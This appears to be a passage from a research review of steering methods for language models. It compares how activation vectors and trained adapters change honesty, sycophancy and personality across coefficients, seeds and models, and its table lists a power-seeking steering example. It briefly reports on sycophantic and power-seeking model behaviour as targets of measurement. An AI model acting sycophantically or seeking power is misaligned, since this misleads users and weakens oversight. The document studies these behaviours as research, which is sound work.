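Reversing the sign of a steering coefficient often does not reverse its effect. On the mathematics problems in the study by Chen and colleagues, contrastive activation addition at both 180 and −180 raised Gemma's rate of honest answers from 24.3% to 45.7% and lowered its rate of sycophantic answers from 57.1% to 18.6%. An operator who tested only −180 would have seen the model apparently become more honest and concluded that the vector worked.

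PAS was more balanced but not symmetric, since it could lower honesty by 18.0 points and raise it by 13.5. An intervention can also have little room to increase a behaviour that the model already shows nearly all the time, and this limit does not reflect the quality of the steering direction.

Most of these studies report little about variation between seeds. Clark's *AntiPaSTO* gives the clearest warning, because the variation in its scores between seeds was larger than many of the differences it was meant to detect. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), which extracts several basis vectors instead of one difference in means, repeated its procedure with a second seed. The new vectors again extracted concepts better than the difference in means did for every model and layer tested. They represented broadly similar concepts, but their number and level of detail changed, so an operator couldn't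 assume that a particular vector would keep its meaning after another run.

Differences between models are harder to avoid. Chen and colleagues needed different coefficient ranges for different models, and *Disentangling Steering Vectors* sets its weak, intermediate and strong coefficients separately for every model and layer, based on output quality. Scaling the vectors to a common length would reduce this difference, but it wouldn't fix a case like Qwen's, where the same method moved behaviour in the wrong direction on two of three datasets.

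### Which trained methods have full curves?

The published evidence on trained interventions covers very different numbers of coefficients:

| Trained intervention | Coefficients reported | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors, LoRA and weight edits, language modelling and RePS (Xu and colleagues) | Full curves on both sides of zero | Probabilities of prepared answers |
| Interpolated pairs of adapters (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis) | Full curves, including some beyond the trained ends | Classifier scores for style |
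| Personality adapters (*Persona Cartography*) | A range of scales | Personality traits |
| Personality sliders (Hoppe and colleagues) | Curves for three traits, without settings that fail the perplexity limit | GPT-4 scores of short answers |
| BiPO's power-seeking example (Cao and colleagues) | −2, −1, 1 and 2 | Written answers to one question |
| *AntiPaSTO* (Clark) | −1, 0 and 1 | Yes-or-no answers |
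| Contrastive weight steering (comparison by Perin and colleagues) | One selected strength in each direction | Judge scores of written answers |
| Combined style adapters (Kunda and colleagues) | 0 and 1 | Presence of each style |

The most detailed curves for RePS measure the probabilities of prewritten answers, while tests of generated answers often cover only a few strengths. *AntiPaSTO* uses the loss that most explicitly encourages order, but it has no published results between its trained settings. Testing it at −0.5 and 0.5 would require no further training and would show whether behaviour stays in order between the three coefficients used in training.
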